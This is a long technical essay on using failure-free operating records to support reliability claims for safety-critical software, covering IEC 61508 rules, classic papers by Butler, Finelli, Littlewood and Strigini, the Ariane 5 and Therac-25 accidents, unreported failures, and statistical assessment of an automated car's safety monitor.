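Analog Devices defends the lower end of the band on the grounds that a component is only one part of a safety function, which might also include a valve, a relay and a second sensor, so it should use up only about a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole function. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but an engineer who has worked out the component's actual share should use that instead. If the analysis shows that the component needs a failure rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a claim at 95% confidence requires 5.7 million hours without failure, and neither end of the band is relevant.

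Annex D's figures for on-demand functions come from the same calculation, with one demand a year (the most that IEC 61508 allows in its low-demand mode) and a year rounded up to 10,000 hours. Dividing 30 million hours by 10,000 gives 3,000 demands for SIL 2, which would take a single unit 3,000 years at that rate.

The 2016 proposal needs much less data because it assumes that most failures of the component are harmless to the aircraft. Mutuel and colleagues set the required period to C/P, where P is the permitted probability per hour of the aircraft-level failure and C is the component's contribution to it. Their published periods imply a C of about 1 in 1,000 at every level. For level A, 10⁻³ divided by 10⁻⁹ gives 10⁶ hours. A component could therefore fail once in a million hours if only one in a thousand of its failures led to catastrophe. A well-protected component may meet that condition,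 but the applicant would have to prove it, and Mutuel and colleagues think an applicant is unlikely to be able to produce a value for C.

Their formula also leaves out the factor of 3. A component that fails once in a million hours on average has a 37% chance of surviving a million hours, so a million hours without failure gives only 63% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. Their general rule for the period is looser still because it allows "no more than one failure", and one failure lowers the confidence to 26%.

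EN 50129 and ED-153 are harder to criticise on these grounds, because neither presents its hours as proof of a failure rate. EN 50129 lists them alongside a safety analysis, and ED-153 treats its periods as minimum values that may not satisfy every objective. But a supplier could meet the minimum hours and claim the SIL as if the hours had established it.

Some rules also set a minimum in calendar time. The minimum is two years in EN 50129 and in the European Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on off-the-shelf hardware. Under the agency's guidance, sufficient experience also means more than a million hours in aircraft or other safety applications for level A, and more than 100,000 for level B. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) gives the minimum in IEC 61508 as one year. Without a calendar minimum, a supplier with 10,000 units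 could log a million hours in just over four days, before a fault that takes a week of continuous running could appear. The DO-278A rules for counting several copies have a similar purpose, since they require at least one copy to have run long enough to support a claim that the software is stable.

### How long a fleet must run

Supporting a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a failure. If 10,000 units of the same version run day and night, they reach that total after 3,000 hours each, or 125 days. A rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 300,000 hours per unit, or 34 years. If each unit runs for only eight hours a day, the two periods become about a year and 103 years.

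For a mass-produced part, 10⁻⁷ is therefore a realistic claim, but 10⁻⁹ is realistic only if the supplier has far more than 10,000 units. A million units running continuously would reach 10⁻⁹ in 125 days, while 10,000 would take 34 years. The supplier would also have to leave the software unchanged for the whole period, and few would go 34 years without an update.

Aircraft fleets are much smaller than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, 1,000 aircraft flying over 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they don't think it unreasonable to require this of each. The 10% figure implies about 100 million flight hours in total. If the fleet flew all of them without a failure, the record would support only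 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence. The aircraft would reach the end of their service lives before their record could show that they met the requirement.

Some requirements are even stricter. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours. Daniels and Tudor point out that part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, although part 7 states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such techniques.

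### Butler and Finelli: no way round the testing

Two papers published in 1993 explain why this gap is so hard to close. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that must have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Establishing the required failure rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a project can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

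They then examine two ways of avoiding the wait. One is a reliability-growth model. They use data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions, as its developers removed one bug after another. A system that reads ten inputs a second needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour target. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would reach that probability after removing 23 bugs, but they would have to run the program for about 340,000 years to find the last one.

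The other is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, that is a system failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and testers could establish each version's failure rate in a practical amount of time. But if the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

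Experiments gave good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. With more reliable software, even a test with no joint failures would not show independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then concluded that the versions were independent, they would claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

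Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception to the argument for systems that get inputs rarely but can process each one quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure at their target is 1.3 years instead of more than a million. They set such cases aside because their subject is real-time control, where a flight computer may read ten inputs a second. They also warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to check whether each answer is right. But the exception matters for protection systems that act only in an emergency, because they have to handle far fewer demands.

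### Littlewood and Strigini: an even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a system is to run for another t hours without a failure if it has already run for t hours without one, which is closer to what the system's owner wants to know.

They used Bayesian statistics, which begins with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with the data. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they chose a distribution that in effect treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

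t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours likewise requires a record of a billion failure-free hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100 is 91%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An owner who wants to be 99% sure of a year without failure needs a failure-free record of 99 years.

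One can fairly object that nobody is this ignorant, since the engineers know who built the system and how. An observer who starts with a better opinion of the system will also end with one. But Littlewood and Strigini show that 1,000 hours of testing add almost nothing to that opinion if the goal is an even chance of a million hours without failure. The testers essentially have to believe in the million before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini also found that the classical and Bayesian methods generally agree to within a factor of ten, which is small compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

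A strong prior belief would need its own evidence, and they examined one obvious source, the developer's past success. If a development method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all n of its previous uses, and the observer has no other information, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system is not ultra-reliable. The calculation also assumes that somebody could verify that the first ten systems were ultra-reliable. Combining this evidence with a long failure-free test improves the result, but not dramatically in their analysis.

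The official requirement of 10⁻⁹ for civil aircraft excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk, even if engineers must then admit that nobody can show the target has been met. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes two opposing responses from critics. One group wants to abandon probabilities for design faults, because asking for them wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Another group used the 1993 argument that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ to defend existing certification practice, saying regulators were right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views because the choice between certification practices depends on which one makes accidents rarer, which is a question about probabilities.

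They also point out that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit beyond which software can't be validated, though other writers often cite it for one, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers have extended it by making very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system for the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, had a target of 10⁻⁹ per demand, and supporting that at 95% confidence would take 3 billion demands without a failure.

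In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but finds that in practice the bound is too high for critical systems such as avionics. Littlewood and Strigini see three honest responses when a requirement is out of reach. The operator can keep the system out of service or use it while admitting to limited confidence in its safety, or the authorities can set a less demanding requirement, at least for the system's first years, and publicly defend it as a decision about acceptable risk.

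## When does past use predict future use?

The zero-failure bound is correct only if the outcome of one demand has no effect on the next, and if the probability of failure, p, is the same each time. Using the result for a new job also requires p to be the same there. For software, these requirements come down to five conditions:

- One version produced the whole record, and the supplier is offering that same version.
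- The operational profile is the same in the new use as in the old one.
- Demands are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't alter the chance of failure on the next.
- The probability of failure is constant.
- Each run starts from a known state.

The calculation also takes for granted that somebody noticed and logged every failure.

Some applicants ignore even the first condition. In a mailing-list message, *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, Ladkin (2015) reported anecdotes of applicants who match their hours to the table in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 and ask for approval, although the software has been through many versions. Suppose ten versions in a row each ran for 30,000 hours without failure. The total of 300,000 hours would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95% confidence. But a fault introduced in the tenth version could not have appeared in the other nine,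 so only the current version's own 30,000 hours count, and they support only 10⁻⁴.

### Memory between runs

Programs can carry information from one run to the next, which makes the outcomes dependent. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, gives the example of a one-byte counter that typically goes up by three or four in each run and triggers an error when it passes 255. If the counter starts at zero and nobody resets it, the program first fails between the 64th and 86th runs. After 60 clean runs, the formula gives 95% confidence that p is no more than about 5%, but the program is certain to fail within the next 26 runs. Resetting the counter before each run would remove the problem. The temperature sensor's overflowing error log was a fault of this kind.

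A device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency fits the conditions much better. In Ladkin's simplified version, it monitors a single line and must send a shutdown command if the line stays high for a set time. It then resets all its memory to zero. Each run has a defined starting state, a trigger and a result that is either right or wrong, so the runs are as independent as coin tosses.

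Software that needs memory can also qualify. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a function that acts when a temperature rises too fast. They split it into a part that calculates the rate of rise from stored readings and a part that acts when the rate passes a threshold. The mathematics applies to the second part because it needs no memory. If a program resets itself at certain points, an assessor can treat everything it received since the last reset as a single input. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, concludes that the restriction to software without memory is "not as severe as it first appears".

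### The strict reading

An operating system is a much harder case. The client with 100 million failure-free hours of operating-system use assumed a constant failure rate per hour. In his conference paper, Ladkin objects that if events inside the system have made a failure inevitable within microseconds, the chance of failure in that interval is 1, while in an equally short interval just after start-up it is close to zero. This objection is weak, because an assessor can't see the internal state, and a constant rate describes what the assessor can predict without seeing it. Ladkin expects that somebody could find a way around his counterexample.

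The alternative is to treat everything from start-up to shutdown as one run. A single input is then the complete series of signals the system received while it was on, including their relative timing. It is very unlikely that any such series has occurred twice, and the record covers only a tiny fraction of those possible. Ladkin and Littlewood require the future distribution of inputs to match the past one: "Not merely similar; but identical." They take this to mean that exactly the recorded series must occur again, and they can't see how anyone could show that.

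The starting state is a problem too. Linux reportedly leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to supply its random-number generator, so data from one run carries over into the next. Annex D nevertheless calls its method "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

The mathematics requires only that the process producing the inputs stay the same; the same series need not recur. A shuffled pack of cards almost never comes out in an order anyone has seen before, but 10,000 shuffles still give a good estimate of how often the top card is an ace, provided the dealer keeps shuffling in the same way. For an operating system, it is still hard to show that the process has stayed the same, because nobody can compare two distributions directly when no value ever repeats.

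An assessor has to consider which differences between past and future conditions could cause a different result. Ladkin (2022) gives the example of a manufacturer of fair coins that made all its test tosses indoors, in summer, during office hours. A customer wants to toss the coins in a beer garden on winter evenings. The time of day has no plausible effect on a coin, but the wind may well have one, so the indoor tests aren't enough to show that the coins will be fair there.

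### How close is close enough?

Ladkin and Littlewood's best argument for insisting on "identical" input distributions is the example of a hidden maintenance mode. Some critical software has such a mode to let maintainers inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and while it is on, the software routinely fails at its critical job. The customer may not know the combination, and the operating record usually leaves out maintenance sessions because nobody thinks they are relevant. If the new plant occasionally produces the combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new input distributions agree at every other point.

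How much this matters depends on the claim. Let Q be the old profile and Q′ the new one. For an unchanged program, the definition of pfd gives

pfd′ − pfd = Σ [Q′(d) − Q(d)] × w(d)

The probability of failure on demand increases most if the program fails on every input that became more likely and on none that became less likely. It can therefore rise by at most the total probability that shifted from some inputs to others.

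Suppose the maintenance combination never occurred in the old plant, but occurs on 1 demand in 10,000 in the new one and causes a failure on only that demand. A supplier with 3,000 failure-free demands from the old plant can claim a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In the new plant, this rises to 1.1 in 1,000, which hardly matters. A supplier with 300,000 failure-free demands can claim 1 in 100,000, but in the new plant this rises to 11 in 100,000. If the software stays in maintenance mode for 50 demands each time, the increase is about 50 times larger in both cases. The profiles can differ only by an amount that is small compared with the pfd being claimed, so a claim of 10⁻⁹ allows almost no difference.

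This calculation requires the assessor to know what the inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors who were checking software for a moderately critical application. The developer assured them that the software didn't depend on GPS signals, because it didn't need location data and the developer had deliberately tried to avoid depending on them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of failure-free operation with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

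Ladkin answers Daniels and Tudor's example of a program that fails on 29 February by pointing out that the date can also be an input. The program's failure-free record includes no leap day, and a statistical model usually gives no confidence about an input the software has never processed.

### What a limit theorem relaxes

Schäbe and Braband think approximate conditions are enough. In their model, an output may depend on every input the software has ever received. The software contains several faults, and each causes failures at irregular intervals that may follow any distribution. Schäbe and Braband apply Grigelionis's 1963 theorem that the combined failures approach a Poisson process if the faults act independently and each contributes almost nothing to the total in any given period. In a Poisson process, failures arrive at a constant rate regardless of what happened before.

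Many faults that each recur at fixed intervals can together resemble a random process. Suppose a program has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure exactly every 100,000 hours from its own random starting point. In any given 1,000 hours, each fault has a 1% chance of causing a failure, so the chance of no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. A Poisson process averaging one failure per 1,000 hours gives nearly the same chance, 36.8%.

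Littlewood, who later wrote the strict paper with Ladkin, had found a similar result. Schäbe and Braband quote his 1975 remark that this result gives "carte blanche to the reliability engineer to assume a Poisson distribution".

The theorem doesn't require the software to be memoryless or each fault to strike in a particular random pattern. The other conditions still apply. The process that triggers the faults must be stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The environment must therefore stay much the same, and every unit in the record must work in conditions typical of the intended use. A bug fix breaks stationarity, and Schäbe and Braband write that the fixed component usually counts as a different one.

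The theorem is also least useful for the components suppliers most want to qualify, because it describes the sum of many small causes and a component with a long clean record may have only one or two serious faults left. Schäbe and Braband compare it to the central limit theorem, which can fail when one influence dominates. The leap-year program has a single fault that affects every copy on the same day, so running a thousand copies for a year provides no more evidence about it than running one. With so few faults, a constant failure rate can come only from inputs that arrive at random, as they do for the reactor device.

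Both positions require an unchanged version and an unchanged environment, so they are closer than the argument about "identical" suggests. They differ mainly in how much the applicant has to prove. Ladkin and Littlewood want documents showing that every condition holds rigorously, whereas Schäbe and Braband accept conditions that are plausible and hold approximately, with assessors checking them. The second approach is reasonable for a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, but for much stricter claims, a difference between past and future use that is too small for anyone to notice could matter more than the whole operating record.

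### Ariane 5: a clean record on another trajectory

Ariane 5 inherited software from Ariane 4 but flew outside that software's flight profile. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to an instruction in the inherited alignment function. The instruction converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster than on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, the number became too large to convert and the backup guidance computer shut down. The active computer was running the same software and shut down less than a tenth of a second later.

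The designers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, believing that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, they were right about the variable that later caused the Ariane 5 failure, because the trajectory kept it within the limit. For Ariane 5, the project partners agreed to leave the trajectory out of the guidance system's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

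Schäbe and Braband credit the component with 116 error-free missions on Ariane 4, of about an hour each. That count runs to 2003, so the record was shorter when Ariane 5 flew in 1996. An hour per mission also overstates the alignment function's operating time, because it ran for only about 40 seconds after each lift-off, or 1.3 hours over all 116 flights. If each flight counts as one demand, 116 error-free flights support a failure probability of at most about 1 in 39 at 95% confidence.

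The software had always mishandled large values of this variable, but their probability on Ariane 4's trajectory was zero, so even a million more such flights would not have revealed the fault.

The Ariane 4 record may have made the fault harder to find. The designers let the alignment function keep running after lift-off only for commonality with Ariane 4, and the board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well there. In 1992 the project also decided to leave the real guidance units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. The board called it a "definite risk" to assume that separate qualification or previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it.

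### Therac-25: treatments are not hours

The first Therac-25 machines entered use in 1983 and apparently ran without incident until June 1985. Schäbe and Braband estimate 50,000 failure-free operating hours for that period. They assume that the eleven machines ran for a total of 20 machine-years up to 1987, treating 20 patients a day on 250 working days a year, which gives 100,000 treatments. They assign half of these to the period before the first overdose and count each treatment as one operating hour.

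Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, writes that the software worked "tens of thousands of times" before it overdosed anyone, and that number is plausible. One clinic, in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients in its first two years with the machine. A patient there was prescribed 6,000 rads in doses of 180, or about 33 sessions. If that was typical, the clinic gave some 16,500 treatments in two years, or 33 per working day. Rose (1994), in *Fatal Dose*, gives a lower figure of 20,000 irradiations before the first overdose, but she refers to "the region's cancer patients" and may not be counting all the machines.

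The number of hours is much too high. A sample operator's screen in Leveson's account shows a prescribed beam time of one minute. At that length, 50,000 treatments come to about 830 hours. If a machine instead counts as operating throughout an eight-hour working day, ten machine-years come to 20,000 hours. The manufacturer's quality assurance manager first told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant hours of use.

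| Measure of exposure | Amount without failure | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beam time | 830 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour |
| Manufacturer's "hours of use" | 2,700 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour |
| Working day | 20,000 hours | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| One hour per treatment | 50,000 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Treatments | 50,000 treatments | 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment |

The manufacturer's figure has no stated period, so some of those hours may date from after the first overdose. Even at 50,000 hours the record was too short for SIL 1, and these corrections put it further from that requirement.

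The best unit is the treatment, because each treatment is a demand. At 20 treatments a day, a machine with a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment would overdose a patient about once every three years. The probability looks better than it is because it falls in the SIL 4 band for on-demand functions, which applies only to functions needed less than once a year.

The failure rate probably wasn't constant either. If exposure was equal before and after the first overdose and the rate was constant, the chance that all six known overdoses would fall in the second half is 1 in 64. The equal split is a guess, and heavier use in the later period would make this result less surprising. The overdoses also came in clusters, including two in Tyler within three weeks with the same operator.

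There was, however, a known reason for the rate to rise: operators were learning to type fast enough to trigger the fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the Tyler operator had become quick at correcting the common mistake of typing "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. The manufacturer's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told him that speed mattered.

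The older Therac-20 contained the same fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then not for months. New students made many different mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. A failure rate averaged over the year would have been too low for the first weeks of a class and too high for the rest. Nobody was hurt, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-25 reused some of the Therac-20's routines but relied largely on software for protection, so the older machine's harmless record was no evidence that those routines would be safe in the new one.

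### Rescaling a bound to a new profile

An engineer who knows how the profile will change may be able to adjust the old bound instead of discarding it. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts the bound according to how often each part of the program runs.

In one model, developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the chance that it stays hidden for T tests and appears on the next is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. Frequent faults have probably been fixed by then, and very rare ones are unlikely to appear on the next test. Whatever λ is, this chance is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With N faults, the program's probability of failure on the next test is therefore below N/(eT). For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

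To rescale this bound, Bishop divides the program into segments, which are stretches of code without branches. Segment j has L(j) of the program's L lines and runs q(j) times per test under the old profile and q′(j) times under the new one. The bound must then be multiplied by

S = Σ [L(j) / L] × [q′(j) / q(j)]

His small example has three segments of ten lines each:

| Segment | Old runs per test | New runs per test | Ratio |
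|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common branch | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Rare branch | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

The average of the three ratios, S, is 17.2, so the bound becomes about 17 times worse. Almost all of the increase comes from the rare branch, and testing that branch separately can reduce it. If the record contains 10,000 tests, the rare branch has run about 100 times. Another 4,900 runs of that branch would lower its ratio to 1 and S to 0.84.

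Bishop tried the method on a program that calculates a reactor's power and decides whether to shut it down. Changing from inputs near the middle of the range to inputs near the extremes gave a scale factor of 346. When the original tests had covered the range evenly, changing to either of these profiles gave a factor between 0.9 and 1.21. He also checked the method using 12 known faults in this program and 28 in another, and the failure probabilities after a change of profile stayed within the rescaled bounds.

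The method needs far more information than an operating record usually contains. It requires instrumenting the program, counting how often each segment runs under both profiles, and estimating the number of faults. A segment that never ran in the old use would give an infinite ratio, so Bishop treats it as if it had run 1/(eT) times per test. He also assumes that each fault lies in a single segment, that every line is equally likely to contain one, and that the failure rate is proportional to how often the faulty segment runs. The scale factor is an average over all segments, so it predicts poorly when only one fault remains. In the small example, a single fault in the rare branch would cause failures 50 times as often, while the average predicts 17 times.

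Bishop acknowledges that the proportionality assumption can be challenged, because the values passing through a segment can change while its execution rate stays the same. This happened on Ariane 5. The alignment function ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so execution counts would have given its conversion instruction a ratio of about 1, while its chance of failure went from zero to near certainty. A plain neural network is an extreme case because it performs the same arithmetic on every input, so its ratios stay at 1 however much the profile changes.

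## Would the failures have been noticed and recorded?

The bounds so far are calculated as if every failure had been recorded. When a supplier says that no customer has reported a problem with its temperature sensors, it may be that none failed, or that operators restarted the ones that froze and didn't report the failures.

Redundancy hides some failures. If two sensors watch the same pipe and one sticks, the other still shuts the plant down, and nobody has a reason to inspect the first. The Therac-20's hardware circuits hid a software fault in the same way. Analog Devices notes that other failures go unreported because they are too minor, or because they are software glitches that users have learned to tolerate and that vanish before anyone can reproduce them. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that some products cannot trap errors, so they continue with wrong results and give no sign of it.

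The exposure estimate can also be wrong, usually in the supplier's favour. Some shipped units may be spares in a storeroom, and the calendar time since delivery is longer than the running time.

Manufacturers can miss even car crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) describes gaps in Tesla's crash data. A car can report a crash only if it has mobile reception and its antenna survives, and Tesla mostly receives data only when an airbag or similar device goes off. Airbags go off in 18% of the crashes that US police report. The investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

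Counting rules can exclude further failures from the record. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla counts a crash as involving its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before. NHTSA examined 55 Autopilot crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering unintentionally, and 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. A five-second rule based on when the steering was last active could have excluded the other 12.

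### Correcting for missed failures

Suppose each failure has probability d of entering the record. A component that fails with probability p per demand then produces a recorded failure with probability pd, so its chance of a clean record over n demands is (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the bound at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/(nd)

If only a tenth of failures are recorded (d = 0.1), 3,000 demands without a recorded failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100 demands. To claim 1 in 1,000, the supplier would need 30,000 demands without a recorded failure. If Tesla's telemetry recorded every crash in which an airbag deployed and no others, d would be about 0.18 for police-reported crashes, and any upper bound on their rate would be 5.6 times higher than if all of them were recorded.

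Overstated exposure has the same effect. The sensor's 500,000-hour record seemed long enough to support its target of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If a fifth of those hours belong to units on a shelf and customers report one failure in ten, the record is equivalent to only 500,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 40,000 hours. That supports a claim of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 7.5 times the target.

An assessor can't calculate d, the fraction of failures that were noticed and recorded, from the record because it omits the other failures. One way to estimate d is to compare customers' reports with the error logs inside a sample of returned sensors. But a single d assumes that all failures are equally easy to notice. Suppose users always report a dead display and never notice a reading that is 5°C too low. All the known failures will be dead displays, so d will look close to 1 even though the record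 provides no evidence about low readings.

*The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) found that testers who miss some failures can still support very low failure probabilities. However, their confidence level is limited unless they can make very strong assumptions about how they detect failures, which is unlikely in practice. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the logging system cannot detect a component's failures, a bad component has at least a 5% chance of a clean record, however long the record is, so no number of demands can support a reliability claim at 99% confidence.

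### When the right output is itself in doubt

An engineer can check a suspect temperature sensor against a good thermometer. Learned components often do jobs that have no such reference, so someone has to decide which outputs were wrong before counting the failures.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) works through the example of a safety monitor in an automated car. The main driving software proposes a manoeuvre, and the monitor allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. Each decision is one demand. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a missed alarm).

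If the monitor allows the manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, an analyst can check what happened next against a safety rule fixed in advance. If the monitor brakes, the car stops safely whether or not it needed to brake, so the analyst has to use the data from before the intervention to simulate what the car would have done without it. The simulation may also have to include how other drivers would have reacted.

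In Salako and Muhammad's made-up log, the monitor intervenes three times in a row. The second time, the car is travelling at 14.9 metres per second and closing at 7.5 metres per second on an object 23.1 metres away. The third time, it is travelling at 14.8 metres per second and closing at 7.3 on an object 22.4 metres away. In both cases a collision is about 3.1 seconds away, but the log marks the second intervention as necessary and the third as a false alarm. An analyst who had kept only speed, distance and closing speed could not have told which was which.

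These verdicts depend on the simulator's accuracy. If its simulated drivers react too slowly, it will predict collisions that would not have happened, and needless braking will be recorded as a success. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such reconstructions may not be definitive, but they assume in their calculations that the verdicts are right.

### How a coarse log defeats a cautious assessor

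A log can leave out too much even when its verdicts are correct. Salako and Muhammad compare a detailed log, which counts false alarms and missed alarms separately, with a coarse one, which gives only the total number of failures. They ask how confident an assessor can be that the probability of either kind of failure on a given decision is below some bound b.

Before seeing any operating data, the assessor is 90% confident that the developers met a target of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per decision. The assessor also believes that no classifier is perfect. In one version of this belief, the total failure probability has a tiny lower bound. In a stricter version, the probabilities of false alarms and missed alarms each have a lower bound, set at 10⁻¹⁵ in the numerical example.

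The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs and the data. Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, one for each combination of log and floor. In each, the lowest confidence belongs to a sceptic who considers only two possible classifiers. One meets the target but was as unlikely as possible to produce the observed log. The other is worse than b and was as likely as possible to produce it. If G is the probability of the log under the good classifier and B its probability under the bad one, then

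confidence = 0.9G / (0.9G + 0.1B)

As long as the monitor never fails, all four theorems give the same answer, because there are no failures whose type could matter. Now suppose it makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a particular b, and then fails once. The assessor's confidence drops, and the monitor has to earn it back with further correct decisions:

| Log | Belief about the floor | Further correct decisions needed |
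|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Either version | About 10¹⁰ |
| Detailed | Each type has a floor | About 10¹³ |
| Detailed | Only the total has a floor | No number is enough |

The monitor can make up for the failure by running about 1% longer if the log is coarse, but it has to run more than ten times as long as it already has if the log is detailed and each type has its own floor.

The bottom row follows from what the sceptic is free to believe. If only the total has a floor, the sceptic can believe that a good classifier occasionally misses alarms but never raises a false one. A good classifier then could not have produced even one false alarm, so G is zero and the confidence stays at zero. If the log records only "one failure", a good classifier could still have produced it. A floor for each type of failure keeps G above zero, but G can be as low as that floor allows.

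An assessor with a coarse log could therefore use the most pessimistic method available and still claim too much, because the method guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model it is given. Salako and Muhammad propose running the detailed calculation for every possible mix of failure types and keeping the lowest result. With two failures of unknown type, that means trying two false alarms, two missed alarms, and one of each. If only the total has a floor, every mix gives zero, so a properly cautious assessor can claim no confidence.

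Few engineers would hold beliefs as extreme as the sceptic's, but the gap doesn't depend much on the exact floor. By the same formula, raising both floors a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², would reduce the 10¹³ decisions by only about 60%. The scale of the example is a bigger limitation. At ten decisions a second, one car would take about 2,850 years to make 9 × 10¹¹ decisions, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive their targets from accident rates. The result is a good reason to record failure types, but it is not an estimate of how wrong any actual safety claim is.

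They also tested what happens if the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. As a clean record grows, the worst-case confidence at first rises, as it should, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run might mean that the monitor is good, or that the car has been in a long spell of easy conditions, in which even a bad monitor would rarely fail.

### Disengagements as a stand-in for failures

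Serious accidents are rare, so analysts have counted more frequent events instead. For automated cars on test, they have usually counted disengagements, in which the car stops driving itself and a human driver takes over. The California Code of Regulations required companies to report disengagements that followed a detected failure of the technology or were needed for safe operation.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns against inferring safety from these disengagement counts. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation well, or because the ride is uncomfortable. Sometimes neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash. The count therefore includes harmless events and leaves out some dangerous ones. A company judged on its disengagement rate also has an incentive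 to lower the rate without making the car safer.

Test drivers also become less watchful as the car improves and they come to trust it. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations in a given distance and its drivers catch 95 of them. After an update, it gets into only 50 over the same distance, but the drivers catch only 40. Disengagements fall from 95 to 40, while the dangerous situations that nobody caught double from 5 to 10.

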